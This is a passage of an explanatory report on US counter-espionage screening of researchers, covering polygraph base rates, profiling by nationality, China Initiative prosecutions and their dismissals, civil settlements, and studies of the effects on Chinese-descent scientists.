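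Passing a polygraph test is also weak evidence of innocence. Under the lenient setting, an employee's chance of being a spy falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245 after a pass. Yet the National Research Council found that many officials believe passing clears someone. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. The reviewers calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three tests over 15 years.

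A better argument for polygraphs is that an employee who expects a test may decide not to steal, and that some people admit things when an examiner presses them. The reviewers thought both effects likely, but found little scientific evidence about deterrence.

The Energy Department later cut the number of employees it expected its polygraph programme to cover from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduced the number of false positives but did not make any individual result more reliable. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer research on polygraphs in criminal cases. They concluded that its quality had changed little and that the main findings of 2003 still stood.

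### Warning signs in convicted spies

Another approach is to ask what past spies had in common. In the 1980s American intelligence agencies began Project Slammer, in which they interviewed spies in prison. An interim report in 1990 described the spies as people who considered themselves special, felt undervalued by their employers and often turned to spying during a personal crisis. Researchers at a Pentagon centre on personnel security built a database of Americans caught spying since 1947. Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff used it to report in 2002 that roughly a quarter had been through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began spying.

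Neither project had a matched group of innocent colleagues, so these findings do not show how spies differ from ordinary employees. Many professors have been through a divorce, and many feel undervalued. Suppose that 25% of recruited insiders and 10% of everyone else have had a recent crisis. Among the 100,000 researchers in the first example, that would be five insiders and about 10,000 innocent people. Learning that someone has had a recent crisis would then raise the chance that they are an insider from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

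Adding more warning signs helps less than it seems to. A divorce can bring debt, drinking and arguments at work, so a manager who counts four warning signs may be seeing the effects of one event. Investigators also look much harder for debts and grudges after an arrest than among people nobody suspects. The studies cover only spies who were caught, most of whom worked for the armed forces or the government, so they would miss a calm, solvent scientist who spies for thirty years without detection.

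Some signs are much more informative because innocent people rarely show them. Many engineers spend months abroad, but very few have a colleague scan their badge at the office while they are away, as Linwei Ding did at Google. A manager can still offer help to an employee who shows signs of stress, which may also make the employee less vulnerable to a recruiter.

### Does nationality or ethnicity predict spying?

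The argument for screening by nationality starts from known cases. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), the lawyer Andrew Kim counted 276 people charged under the Act between 1996 and 2020. Prosecutors accused 46% of stealing for someone in China. The Act covers both trade-secret theft for profit and economic espionage, which is theft to benefit a foreign state. Of the 31 defendants charged with economic espionage, 81% were of Chinese descent. Herbig's later work on the Pentagon database also found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens with foreign ties.

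Even if those proportions are accurate, nationality is a poor test by itself. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 researchers are Chinese citizens, and that 16 of the 20 insiders are among them. Treating the whole group as suspects would include 9,984 innocent people, or 624 for each insider in the group, and would miss the other four insiders.

Combining nationality with the 90% screen would do better. Applied only to the Chinese researchers, the screen would flag about 14 insiders and 100 innocent people, so one flagged person in eight would be guilty instead of one in 57. This is the best case for profiling, and it depends on most insiders belonging to one group. All the innocent people flagged would be Chinese, and a foreign service that learned of the rule would have good reason to recruit someone of another nationality.

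The assumption may come partly from where investigators have looked. If two groups of 10,000 researchers each contain ten thieves, and investigators examine half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will on average find five thieves in the first and one in the second. In their records, the first group will appear to produce five times as many thieves, and if they base a profile on those records, they will focus on that group again.

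Kim's earlier article, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), raised this possibility but could not confirm it or rule it out. The Chinese share of defendants rose from 17% in 1997–2009 to 52% afterwards. The rise might reflect more theft by Chinese defendants, more attention to them, or a legitimate decision to concentrate on China.

The outcomes of prosecutions are more revealing. If prosecutors needed equally strong evidence against everyone, similar shares of each group should be convicted. In Kim's 2021 data, 26% of defendants with Asian names were never found guilty of a serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. These defendants were acquitted, had their charges dropped, or were convicted only of an offence such as lying to investigators.

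| Treatment of defendants | Asian names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Never convicted of a serious crime | 26% | 11% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 31% | 62% |
| Denied bail | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| Average sentence if convicted | 23 months | 12 months |
| Justice Department publicised the charges | 80% | 51% |

*Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) reported broadly similar results. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average, but courts were more likely to dismiss their cases and juries were more likely to acquit them. Those found guilty tended to receive harsher sentences. Share prices of the companies that had allegedly lost secrets also reacted much less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, which may mean investors took those charges less seriously.

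These comparisons suggest that prosecutors charged some Asian defendants on weaker evidence, but do not prove prejudice. Kim inferred ethnicity from names and assumed defendants were US citizens unless a document showed otherwise. He could not account for the value of what they stole, which affects sentences. He also worked with the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns against profiling. Prosecutors may charge early when they fear a suspect will leave for a country with no extradition treaty, although Kim found that only one of 249 defendants released on bail had fled.

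Dropped charges don't prove innocence either. In February 2026 prosecutors dropped cases against three Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan who had spent more than three months in jail over shipments that were mostly tiny worms. The prosecutors gave no reason. Defence lawyers credited intervention by the Chinese government, according to White's *China's government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms* (2026).

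James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese technology acquisition, argues that Kim's method is seriously flawed. In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, he concludes that nationality, rather than ethnicity, matters in these cases. This matters because a government can compel its own citizens in ways it can't compel an American with Chinese parents. But only about half of the defendants of Chinese descent in Kim's data were identified as foreign nationals, so a rule based on citizenship could have missed many of the rest.

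A cost-benefit analysis by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, found that foreign-born spies did enough damage to justify excluding likely spies, but not enough to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China.

### Xiaoxing Xi and Sherry Chen

Two cases that prosecutors abandoned in 2015 show how innocent contact with China can lead to a criminal charge. Xiaoxing Xi, a naturalised US citizen, chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. On 21 May 2015, FBI agents arrested him at gunpoint in front of his family. Prosecutors had charged him with wire fraud, accusing him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making thin superconducting films. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represents him, says in *Xi v. United States* that he had agreed with the company that owned the device not to share the technology.

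The charges were based on four emails about Xi's own published research, not the pocket heater. "They should have consulted experts," he said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2025). His lawyers did, and specialists in his field, including one of the heater's inventors, explained the mistake in sworn statements. Prosecutors dropped the case in September. The investigation needed an independent second test, and the government could have obtained one by asking an expert to read the emails before it sent armed agents to his house.

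By then Temple had put Xi on leave and removed him as chairman. He told Physics Today that he had nine grants and ten students when the FBI arrested him. Ten years later he had two grants and no students, and had given up one of his two main lines of research.

Xi sued in 2017, and a district judge dismissed most of his claims in 2021. In 2023 a federal appeals court revived the family's claims for damages against the government, ruling that officials have no discretion to violate the Constitution, but upheld the dismissal of his claims against the FBI agent (Justia, *Xi v. Haugen*, 2023). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen* still listed the case as open in June 2026, with no relief granted.

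Sherry Chen, also a naturalised citizen, forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. During a visit to China in 2012 she met a former classmate who had become a vice-minister of water resources, and he asked how the United States paid for reservoir repairs. She looked for an answer at work, including in a federal database of dams that she opened with a colleague's password. She sent him links to public web pages.

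Prosecutors accused her of stealing government data. They also charged her with lying, partly because, as Kim recounts, she had told investigators that she last saw the classmate in "I think, 2011". The correct year was 2012. Investigators who question hundreds of innocent people for a screening programme will hear many such errors. Under US law, a false answer can be a crime even when the conduct that prompted the question was innocent.

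The government dropped all charges against Chen in March 2015, a week before her trial. Her employer dismissed her anyway the following year. In 2018 an administrative judge found that she had been the victim of "gross injustice" and ordered her reinstatement, but the Commerce Department, which runs the weather service, appealed. In 2021 a Senate committee report found that the department's internal security unit, which had first questioned Chen, disproportionately targeted employees of Chinese descent. The department closed the unit that year. It settled with Chen in November 2022 for $550,000 and a further $1.25 million over ten years.

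The Justice Department told members of Congress it had received assurances that race, ethnicity and national origin played no role in either prosecution.

### What a flag should lead to

Security officials can reply, with good reason, that a flag starts an inquiry and is not a verdict, so 1,000 false positives need not mean 1,000 accusations. Most might need only a corrected form or a phone call to the university. If each first inquiry in the original example cost $5,000, checking all 1,018 people would cost about $5 million, or $283,000 for each insider among them. Missing one insider can be far more expensive, for example if that person gives away the design of a new jet engine.

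That calculation leaves out what happens to innocent people while they wait. The CIA at one time had several hundred employees with unresolved polygraph results. Some were in effect suspended for years, with "a devastating effect on morale", according to a commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA. In 2002, the commission recommended that the FBI never punish staff on polygraph results alone. The National Research Council agreed, and warned that false positives can harm security if skilled people resign or decide not to apply.

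Doctors often screen with imperfect tests because a more accurate one can settle the doubtful cases. The reviewers pointed out that no such test exists for someone who fails a polygraph. Research offices can sometimes settle their doubtful cases. A dated contract can show that a foreign job ended before a grant began, and a specialist can read four emails in an afternoon. But if a scientist is suspected of passing on know-how in conversation, there may be no record that could clear her.

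## What did prosecuting academics achieve?

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against spying and theft for China's benefit that lasted until February 2022. Its academic cases led to some convictions for lying and fraud, but no professor was convicted of spying, and almost half of the cases ended in dismissal or acquittal.

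Prosecutors had already charged scientists, including Xiaoxing Xi and Sherry Chen, over contacts with China, but the initiative made such cases a national priority. The Department of Justice said it would prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, protect infrastructure from risky foreign investment, and combat covert influence. It also wanted a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", its term for people, such as university researchers, whom China might use to acquire technology.

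The FBI opened far more investigations than prosecutors took to court. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in early 2022 that it opened a new case involving China every 12 hours, according to Lynch, Raymond and Lee (2022). That is about 730 a year, while reporters found only 77 prosecutions in the initiative's first three years.

### Why prosecutors charged professors over forms

Economic espionage is hard to prove against a professor. Most university research is intended for publication, so there may be no trade secret to steal, let alone proof of who was meant to benefit. An undisclosed foreign job is much easier to prove, because an investigator can compare the contract with the form that omits it.

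Prosecutors mostly used two laws. One makes it a crime to lie knowingly in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, if the lie is "material", meaning it could affect an agency's decision. The other covers wire fraud, which is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. In wire fraud cases, they argued that a scientist who hid a Chinese post had tricked the agency into paying for a grant. Wire fraud carries up to twenty years in prison, compared with five for most false statements.

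Prosecutors often bring a lesser charge when the evidence of a worse crime is classified or abroad, and that can be legitimate. But a jury can judge only the crime charged. If the department suspected a professor of spying but charged him with leaving a disclosure question blank, a conviction proved only that he had left out something he knew he had to report.

### Counting the cases

The department never defined a China Initiative case or published a full list of them. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published its own count of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been found guilty. Nineteen of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Since that law also covers ordinary trade-secret theft, at most a quarter of the cases involved a charge of stealing for a foreign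 state. Another 23 cases were about "research integrity", mainly undisclosed ties.

The reporters described their method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). They compared the press releases on the Justice Department's website with the court records for each case and found that the two did not always match. They then added cases that officials had linked to the initiative but that were missing from the site, such as Gang Chen's. After they sent the department questions, it removed some cases from the page.

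The low conviction rate is partly misleading because many cases were still open and some defendants, including alleged hackers, were in China, where American police could not arrest them. The academic cases are a better test because most of those defendants were in the United States. The department counted 12 academic prosecutions and four convictions by September 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). Using a broader count, Lynch and colleagues found in February 2022 that at least nine of about 20 academic cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics and found more dismissals than convictions.

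Some of the abandoned cases rested on a poor indicator of spying. In July 2021 the department dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers whom it had accused of hiding military ties. FBI analysts had pointed out that a Chinese citizen could belong to the army's civilian service, and that such membership was an "unreliable indicator" of deliberate concealment. Membership was even weaker evidence of technology transfer.

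The department disputed that the defendants' heritage showed prejudice. Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, reviewed the initiative and said he had seen no evidence of racially biased decisions, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. APA Justice, a volunteer group that supports Asian American researchers, disagreed. As in Andrew Kim's data, the outcomes of the cases are better evidence than the defendants' ancestry. The high failure rate in the academic cases suggests that prosecutors charged people too readily.

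### Charles Lieber and Song Guo Zheng

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was the initiative's best-known defendant. Prosecutors said his Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology offered up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had asked him to join the programme. When NIH, which also funded him, asked Harvard about his ties, he gave the university false information that it passed on to NIH.

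These direct answers decided the case, because Lieber could not say that he had misread a form, and both agencies were asking about research they were paying for. In a recorded interview after his arrest, he also admitted bringing cash home from Wuhan without declaring it. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of two false statements, two false tax returns and two failures to report a Chinese bank account. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, followed by six months of home confinement, and fined him $50,000. In 2025 Lieber, one of America's leading nanoscientists, took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

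Song Guo Zheng's deception cost the government more. Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, obtained about $4 million in NIH grants while hiding his membership of a Chinese talent programme and his Chinese grants for overlapping research. In May 2020 FBI agents arrested him in Anchorage, Alaska, as he prepared to board a charter flight to China with two laptops, three phones, several USB drives and silver bars. He pleaded guilty to making false statements on grant applications. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $3.4 million to NIH and about $413,000 to Ohio State.

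Prosecutors also won convictions for theft from a research laboratory. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio, admitted conspiring to steal the hospital's methods for isolating exosomes (tiny particles that cells release) and sell those methods through a company in China. They were sentenced to 33 and 30 months in prison. Their case is much closer than the disclosure cases to the theft that officials had warned about.

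Other convictions were for less than prosecutors had first alleged. *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) describes a Texas A&M materials scientist who admitted making false statements to NASA. The government dropped its fraud and conspiracy charges, and he agreed to a sentence of the 13 months he had already served and to repay an $86,876 grant. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, received a year's probation for not reporting a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. The jury acquitted him of lying to NSF.

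### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. The FBI visited him in 2018, and prosecutors charged him in early 2020 with hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology while he worked on NASA grants. A law bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information about Hu during the investigation. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the government asked for a retrial, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Civil Society China Initiative One Pager* (2024).

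Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu because he found too little evidence that Hu intended to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Hu's university had also given him reason to think that the China restriction did not apply to its staff. The university later gave him his job back.

A defendant would now find part of that reasoning harder to use. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract through a material lie can commit wire fraud even if the customer gets full value. Prosecutors could argue that the same applies to a grant. They would still have to prove that the scientist lied on purpose and that the lie was material, and the case against Gang Chen collapsed over materiality.

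Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of leaving several Chinese roles off an Energy Department grant application. At the press conference announcing the case, Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, questioned Chen's loyalty to the United States. Prosecutors also pointed to millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen. MIT said the money was for a collaboration with the institute, not for Chen personally.

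A year later the Justice Department told the court it could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial" because of new information, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that the agency's application rules at the time did not require Chen to list the roles. Leaving them out therefore could not be a crime. Prosecutors could have asked the agency before they arrested him.

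The next day the government agreed to drop 58 of its 59 charges against Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas. He agreed to plead guilty to the remaining charge, lying to the FBI.

### Franklin Tao and the test of materiality

The case against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, began when a visiting scholar, angry about credit for a paper, threatened to report him as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, then posed as other people to make more accusations. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, but it found that Tao was hiding his dealings with Fuzhou University in China.

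The concealment looked deliberate. In 2017 he applied to the Changjiang Scholar programme, one of the talent programmes now on the Pentagon's list, and Fuzhou offered him a five-year, full-time post. He asked a Kansas colleague whether he could split his time with another university, but said it was in Germany. He recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou and prepared Chinese grant applications. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his university's annual form blank. That December he went to China, where he spent most of his time until his arrest in August 2019. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he signed a final contract with Fuzhou.

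| Stage | What happened to the ten charges |
|---|---|
| Indictment | Seven of wire fraud and three of making false statements |
| Before trial | Prosecutors dropped one of each |
| Jury verdict, 2022 | Guilty on four, not guilty on four |
| Trial judge's ruling, 2022 | Acquittal on three wire-fraud convictions |
| Appeal, 2024 | Reversal of the last conviction, for a false statement |

In July 2024 a federal appeals court voted two to one to reverse the surviving conviction, which concerned the blank form, in an opinion by Judge Nancy Moritz (Moritz (2024), in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*). The majority assumed that the form was false and asked only whether the falsehood was material. Under Supreme Court precedent, a judge must first identify what decision the agency was trying to make, then ask whether the statement could have influenced it. A statement can be material even if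 the agency never relied on it or saw it.

Prosecutors said the form could have influenced the decision whether to fund Tao. But Kansas had submitted his last two federal proposals in October and December 2017, and the agencies had funded both before he filled in the form. The university never applied for more money for him, so there was no pending decision for the form to influence. The form was also an internal document that the university did not send to funders.

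The trial judge had accepted a different theory, that the false form stopped the university from managing Tao's conflicts of interest for NSF, but Moritz rejected this too. NSF's conflict policy then covered only financial interests above $10,000 that the research could affect, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had one. A second job that took up his time was a conflict of commitment, which the policy did not cover. The government also argued that the agencies had suspended Tao's grants once they learned of Fuzhou. Moritz wrote that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime", as the suspensions had come shortly after the indictment.

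Judge Mary Briscoe dissented. She thought it was enough that the agencies would want such information when awarding grants, and noted that they were still paying for Tao's research when he filled in the form. The same court had earlier ruled that a lie can be material even after the official has decided. The majority answered that the agency in that case had not yet issued its decision. The judges disagreed about whether the law protects an agency's continuing interest in honest grant holders or only the decisions it makes.

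If Anna Keller, the fictional battery chemist, left her July course off an NSF application, the omission could be material because NSF could use the form to decide whether to fund her. If she instead left it off an internal university form months after the award, when NSF had no decision pending, she would have the same defence as Tao, but she would still have broken her university's rules.

The ruling binds only federal courts in Kansas and five nearby states, and funders have since closed part of the gap. Keller now has to renew her talent-programme certification every year, so if she lied about membership, she would be lying to NSF itself during the grant. Tao had already lost his job, and he sued to get it back, according to *Professor Scrutinized for Ties to China Sues to Get His Job Back* (2025).

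### Why the department ended the initiative

Olsen announced the end of the China Initiative in a speech on 23 February 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He still considered the Chinese government a uniquely serious threat and believed that real security concerns had driven the Justice Department's work. But he said that grouping the cases under one name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China (Olsen, 2022). He argued that the loss of trust harmed security because it alienated communities that Beijing was targeting. Scientists had also told him that the grant cases were discouraging research.

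He replaced the initiative with a strategy covering several hostile states. His division would supervise academic cases and consider the evidence of intent and materiality, and any connection to national or economic security, before deciding whether criminal charges were appropriate. If a researcher voluntarily corrected an old omission and resolved the agency's inquiry, that would count against prosecution.

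These tests address the weaknesses that caused the cases against Hu, Chen and Tao to fail. But according to WFDD (2022), Olsen did not apply them to cases already in court and said the department still stood behind those cases. Tao's trial began the following month.

### The campaign to bring it back

Supporters of a revival argue that the department gave up a useful programme because of its name. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* (September 2025) called the decision "deeply irresponsible". It said that about 80% of economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade-secret cases had some connection to China. A specialist office could build expertise in Chinese law, companies and intelligence services that an ordinary prosecutor lacks.

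MIT Technology Review contrasted such figures with Kim's lower figure of just under half. The measures differ because Kim's covers earlier years when few cases involved China, and because "some connection" is a looser test than theft for a Chinese beneficiary. Either figure would justify paying close attention to China in theft cases, but they are not evidence about whether prosecutors should handle an incomplete grant form.

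Congress has come close to reviving the programme several times. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it. In the House debate, supporters said the bill would deter infiltration, while Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, called it a rehash of the old programme, according to the Congressional Record (2024). A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with instructions in the accompanying report for the department to set up a new office on Chinese espionage. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, defended the instructions as necessary to counter technology theft, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

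Negotiators removed a proposal to revive the China Initiative in January 2026 after objections from 82 civil rights organisations and more than 1,000 academics and other advocates. Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* reported that the effort had failed. In June, however, a House committee sent the full chamber another bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), which would create a CCP Initiative inside the National Security Division to curb spying on American intellectual property and academic institutions.

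In August 2026, the judge in Linwei Ding's trial threw out his espionage convictions, which had been the main example in an argument for more prosecutions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, had argued in February that the convictions should persuade prosecutors to bring more espionage cases and might be a turning point after years of difficulty in proving intent.

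Some advocates of tighter security think prosecution should not be the main tool. Jeffrey Stoff, who founded the Center for Research Security & Integrity, told a Senate committee that the focus on criminal cases overlooks most of the threats to American research (Stoff, 2025). In his view, much of what China does involves neither espionage nor theft. If he is right, a new initiative could leave most of the problem unaddressed even if it won every case.

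### From professors to institutions

The government has increasingly pursued universities and research institutes for money under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department announced these settlements over undisclosed foreign support:

| Institution | Year | Payment | Alleged omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Andel Research Institute | 2019 | $5.5 million | Chinese grants to two researchers with NIH funding |
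| Ohio State University | 2022 | $875,689 | A professor's Chinese support, on Army, NASA and NSF grants |
| Stanford University | 2023 | $1.9 million | Foreign support for 12 professors |
| University of Maryland | 2024 | $500,000 | Foreign support on five proposals |
| Cleveland Clinic | 2024 | $7.6 million | A lead researcher's foreign support, on three NIH grants |

The last settlement appears to concern a matter that prosecutors had already pursued as a criminal case. In 2020 they charged Qing Wang, a geneticist at the clinic, with fraud over undisclosed Chinese ties, but they dropped the case in July 2021. The government then recovered more money from the clinic than from Zheng, who went to prison.

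Civil cases are easier for the government to win. A criminal jury must have no reasonable doubt, while a civil jury need only find the claim more likely true than not. Recklessness is enough for liability, and the government can recover three times its losses. A false statement must still be material, so a university could raise Tao's defence. Few universities have reason to try, since a trial would be expensive and put them in open conflict with the agencies that fund them.

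Settlements put the cost on institutions that have lawyers and compliance staff, and nobody goes to jail for filling out a form incorrectly. They also leave the allegations untested, because the institution usually pays without admitting liability. A university that has paid millions may then part with the professor, who never had a chance to answer in court. In *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, Samson (2026) reports that Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, described the shift to civil enforcement as less visible and more effective than prosecution.

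### New arrests on campus in 2025 and 2026

Criminal cases have also returned, but most of the new ones concern biological samples at the border rather than grant forms. In June 2025 prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and her boyfriend Zunyong Liu with smuggling a fungus that attacks wheat. The prosecutors called it a potential agroterrorism weapon, although it already infects American crops. Jian pleaded guilty in November to smuggling and lying to investigators. The judge sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, and the government deported her. Liu was in China and has not stood trial.

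Chengxuan Han, a doctoral student from Wuhan, sent packages of roundworm-related material to a Michigan laboratory and lied about them when she arrived in the United States. She pleaded no contest, spent about three months in jail and was deported. Prosecutors later brought the three other Michigan worm cases, then dropped them.

In November 2025 federal agents arrested Youhuang Xiang, a biologist at Indiana University, at Chicago's O'Hare airport. They accused him of smuggling samples of *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and of hiding his membership in the Chinese Communist Party. After four months in detention, he pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026, and the government deported him, Samson reported.

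Such charges avoid the difficulties of the grant cases. Travellers must declare biological samples, and a lie about them is plainly material because the customs officer is deciding whether to let them in. Smuggling can also be dangerous even when the smuggler means no harm, since an undeclared pathogen can escape. But these samples were entering the United States, so the cases provide little evidence about American research leaving it. The guilty pleas are also weaker evidence than trial verdicts, because a jailed foreign researcher who can go home by pleading guilty has a strong reason to do so, however good her defence.

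Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He added that most of the investigations he was referring to had not led to charges. At a House hearing that week, Democrats warned of discrimination, and Greg Stanton complained that the administration had dismantled offices that tracked foreign influence.

### Did the prosecutions deter hidden ties?

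Lelling, who had brought the cases against Lieber and Chen, came to think the department should stop focusing on academics, but he also thought the prosecutions had changed behaviour. He told Lynch and colleagues that researchers with international collaborations were "now scared to not disclose them". This is plausible, because Lieber's arrest was front-page news and a scientist who read about it would have had good reason to check her own forms.

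The available figures cannot confirm that prosecutions deterred scientists from hiding foreign ties. NIH now opens far fewer cases than it did in 2018 and 2019. That could mean that scientists are hiding less, but NIH may also have worked through its old leads, and forms and training improved over the same period. Scientists were also much more likely to lose their jobs than to be prosecuted. About 20 academics faced charges, while 122 scientists in NIH's cases resigned or were dismissed, so NIH's inquiries may have been a stronger deterrent than the prosecutions.

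The number of hidden ties can also fall because researchers have fewer ties overall. Suppose 1,000 researchers had Chinese posts in 2018 and 300 hid them, while in 2022 only 500 had such posts and 100 hid them. The number of hidden posts fell by 200. If researchers had been as likely to hide a post as before, 150 of the 500 would have done so. Better disclosure therefore accounts for 50 of the 200, and the other 150 disappeared because researchers gave up posts, many of which may have been harmless.

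Agencies could test this with records they already hold. They could take random samples of grant applications from 2016 and 2023 and compare each with the applicant's papers, using the same software and reviewers for both years. They would count only ties that the rules in both years required applicants to report. If prosecutions improved disclosure, disclosure of Chinese ties should have improved more than disclosure of German or Canadian ones, with the largest improvement at universities where the FBI had arrested someone. The study would miss ties that leave no public trace, so it could not rule out that some researchers had become better at hiding them.

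Threats of prosecution can also discourage honesty. A scientist who realises in 2026 that she left a Chinese grant off a form in 2022 may fear that correcting it will give prosecutors evidence against her. Olsen's promise of leniency for voluntary corrections was meant to remove that fear, but it depends on prosecutors' discretion, and a later administration can withdraw it.

The professors' cases did not expose any recruited insiders. Someone who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service already risks a long sentence, so up to five more years for submitting a false form is unlikely to deter him.

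## What has the search for insiders cost open science?

A charge of lying on a form may not deter a recruited insider, but it can frighten scientists who have nothing to hide. Several research teams have tried to measure whether those scientists left the country, published less, lost grants or stopped working with Chinese colleagues. Most found losses, but it is much harder to show how much of the loss the investigations caused, because the pandemic, tighter visa rules and better jobs in China came in the same years.

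### Fear and departures

The most quoted figures come from *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Xie, Lin and colleagues. They surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022, around the end of the China Initiative. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the United States. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms.

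The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people the team could reach who chose to answer. Frightened scientists had more reason to answer, and the 2022 preprint *Caught in the Crossfire* acknowledged that this could exaggerate the results. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and nearly as many, 65%, cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. In a 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li, about 51% of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 12% of non-Chinese scientists.

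Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. They found 19,955 between 2010 and 2021, with the yearly number rising from 900 to 2,621. From 2019 to 2021, scientists left at a rate 75% higher than before. In a passage that Chemistry World quoted, they described this increase as "coinciding with" the start of the China Initiative. SCCEI went further and treated the rise as evidence that the initiative pushed people out.

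The count alone can't support that conclusion. Departures were already rising before 2018, and the number of Chinese-born scientists who could leave was growing too. About 5,800 Chinese students earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2020 alone. If the number who could leave doubled, departures could double without anyone feeling less welcome. The count also has no comparison group, such as scientists of Indian descent.

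China's attractions do not explain all of the rise either. The share of people leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%, but the number who went elsewhere also rose, from about 470 in 2010 to about 865 in 2021.

### Papers and citations

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design, difference-in-differences. The study followed two groups of US life scientists from 2015 to 2021: 35,140 who had published with colleagues at Chinese institutions in 2010–14, and 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China. It compared how each group changed after August 2018, when NIH's director wrote to universities about foreign influence. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general shortage of grants, cancels out.

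On average, scientists without Chinese co-authors published 3.0 papers a year both before and after the letter, while those with Chinese co-authors went from 5.9 to 5.8. The second group lost about 0.1 papers a year relative to the first, or roughly 2%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the team estimated the fall at 2.1%. Citations to the papers fell by about 10%.

Two findings suggest that NIH contributed to the losses. The losses were larger in fields that depend more on NIH funding, and they appeared at most universities, not only at those with publicly known investigations. The scientists also failed to replace their Chinese collaborators with collaborators in other countries.

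Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists about the reasons. Two had gone several years without NIH funding, and one had all but closed their laboratory. Others had not been investigated but were reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Some had depended on Chinese laboratories and equipment, or had found their best students through their partners in China.

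### Students who chose other countries

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied 129,223 doctoral students worldwide who had posted their CVs on ORCID, the researcher-identification service. It inferred ethnicity from their names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely, relative to everyone else, to enrol in an American doctoral programme, a fall of about 15%. The drop was steeper among graduates of top universities.

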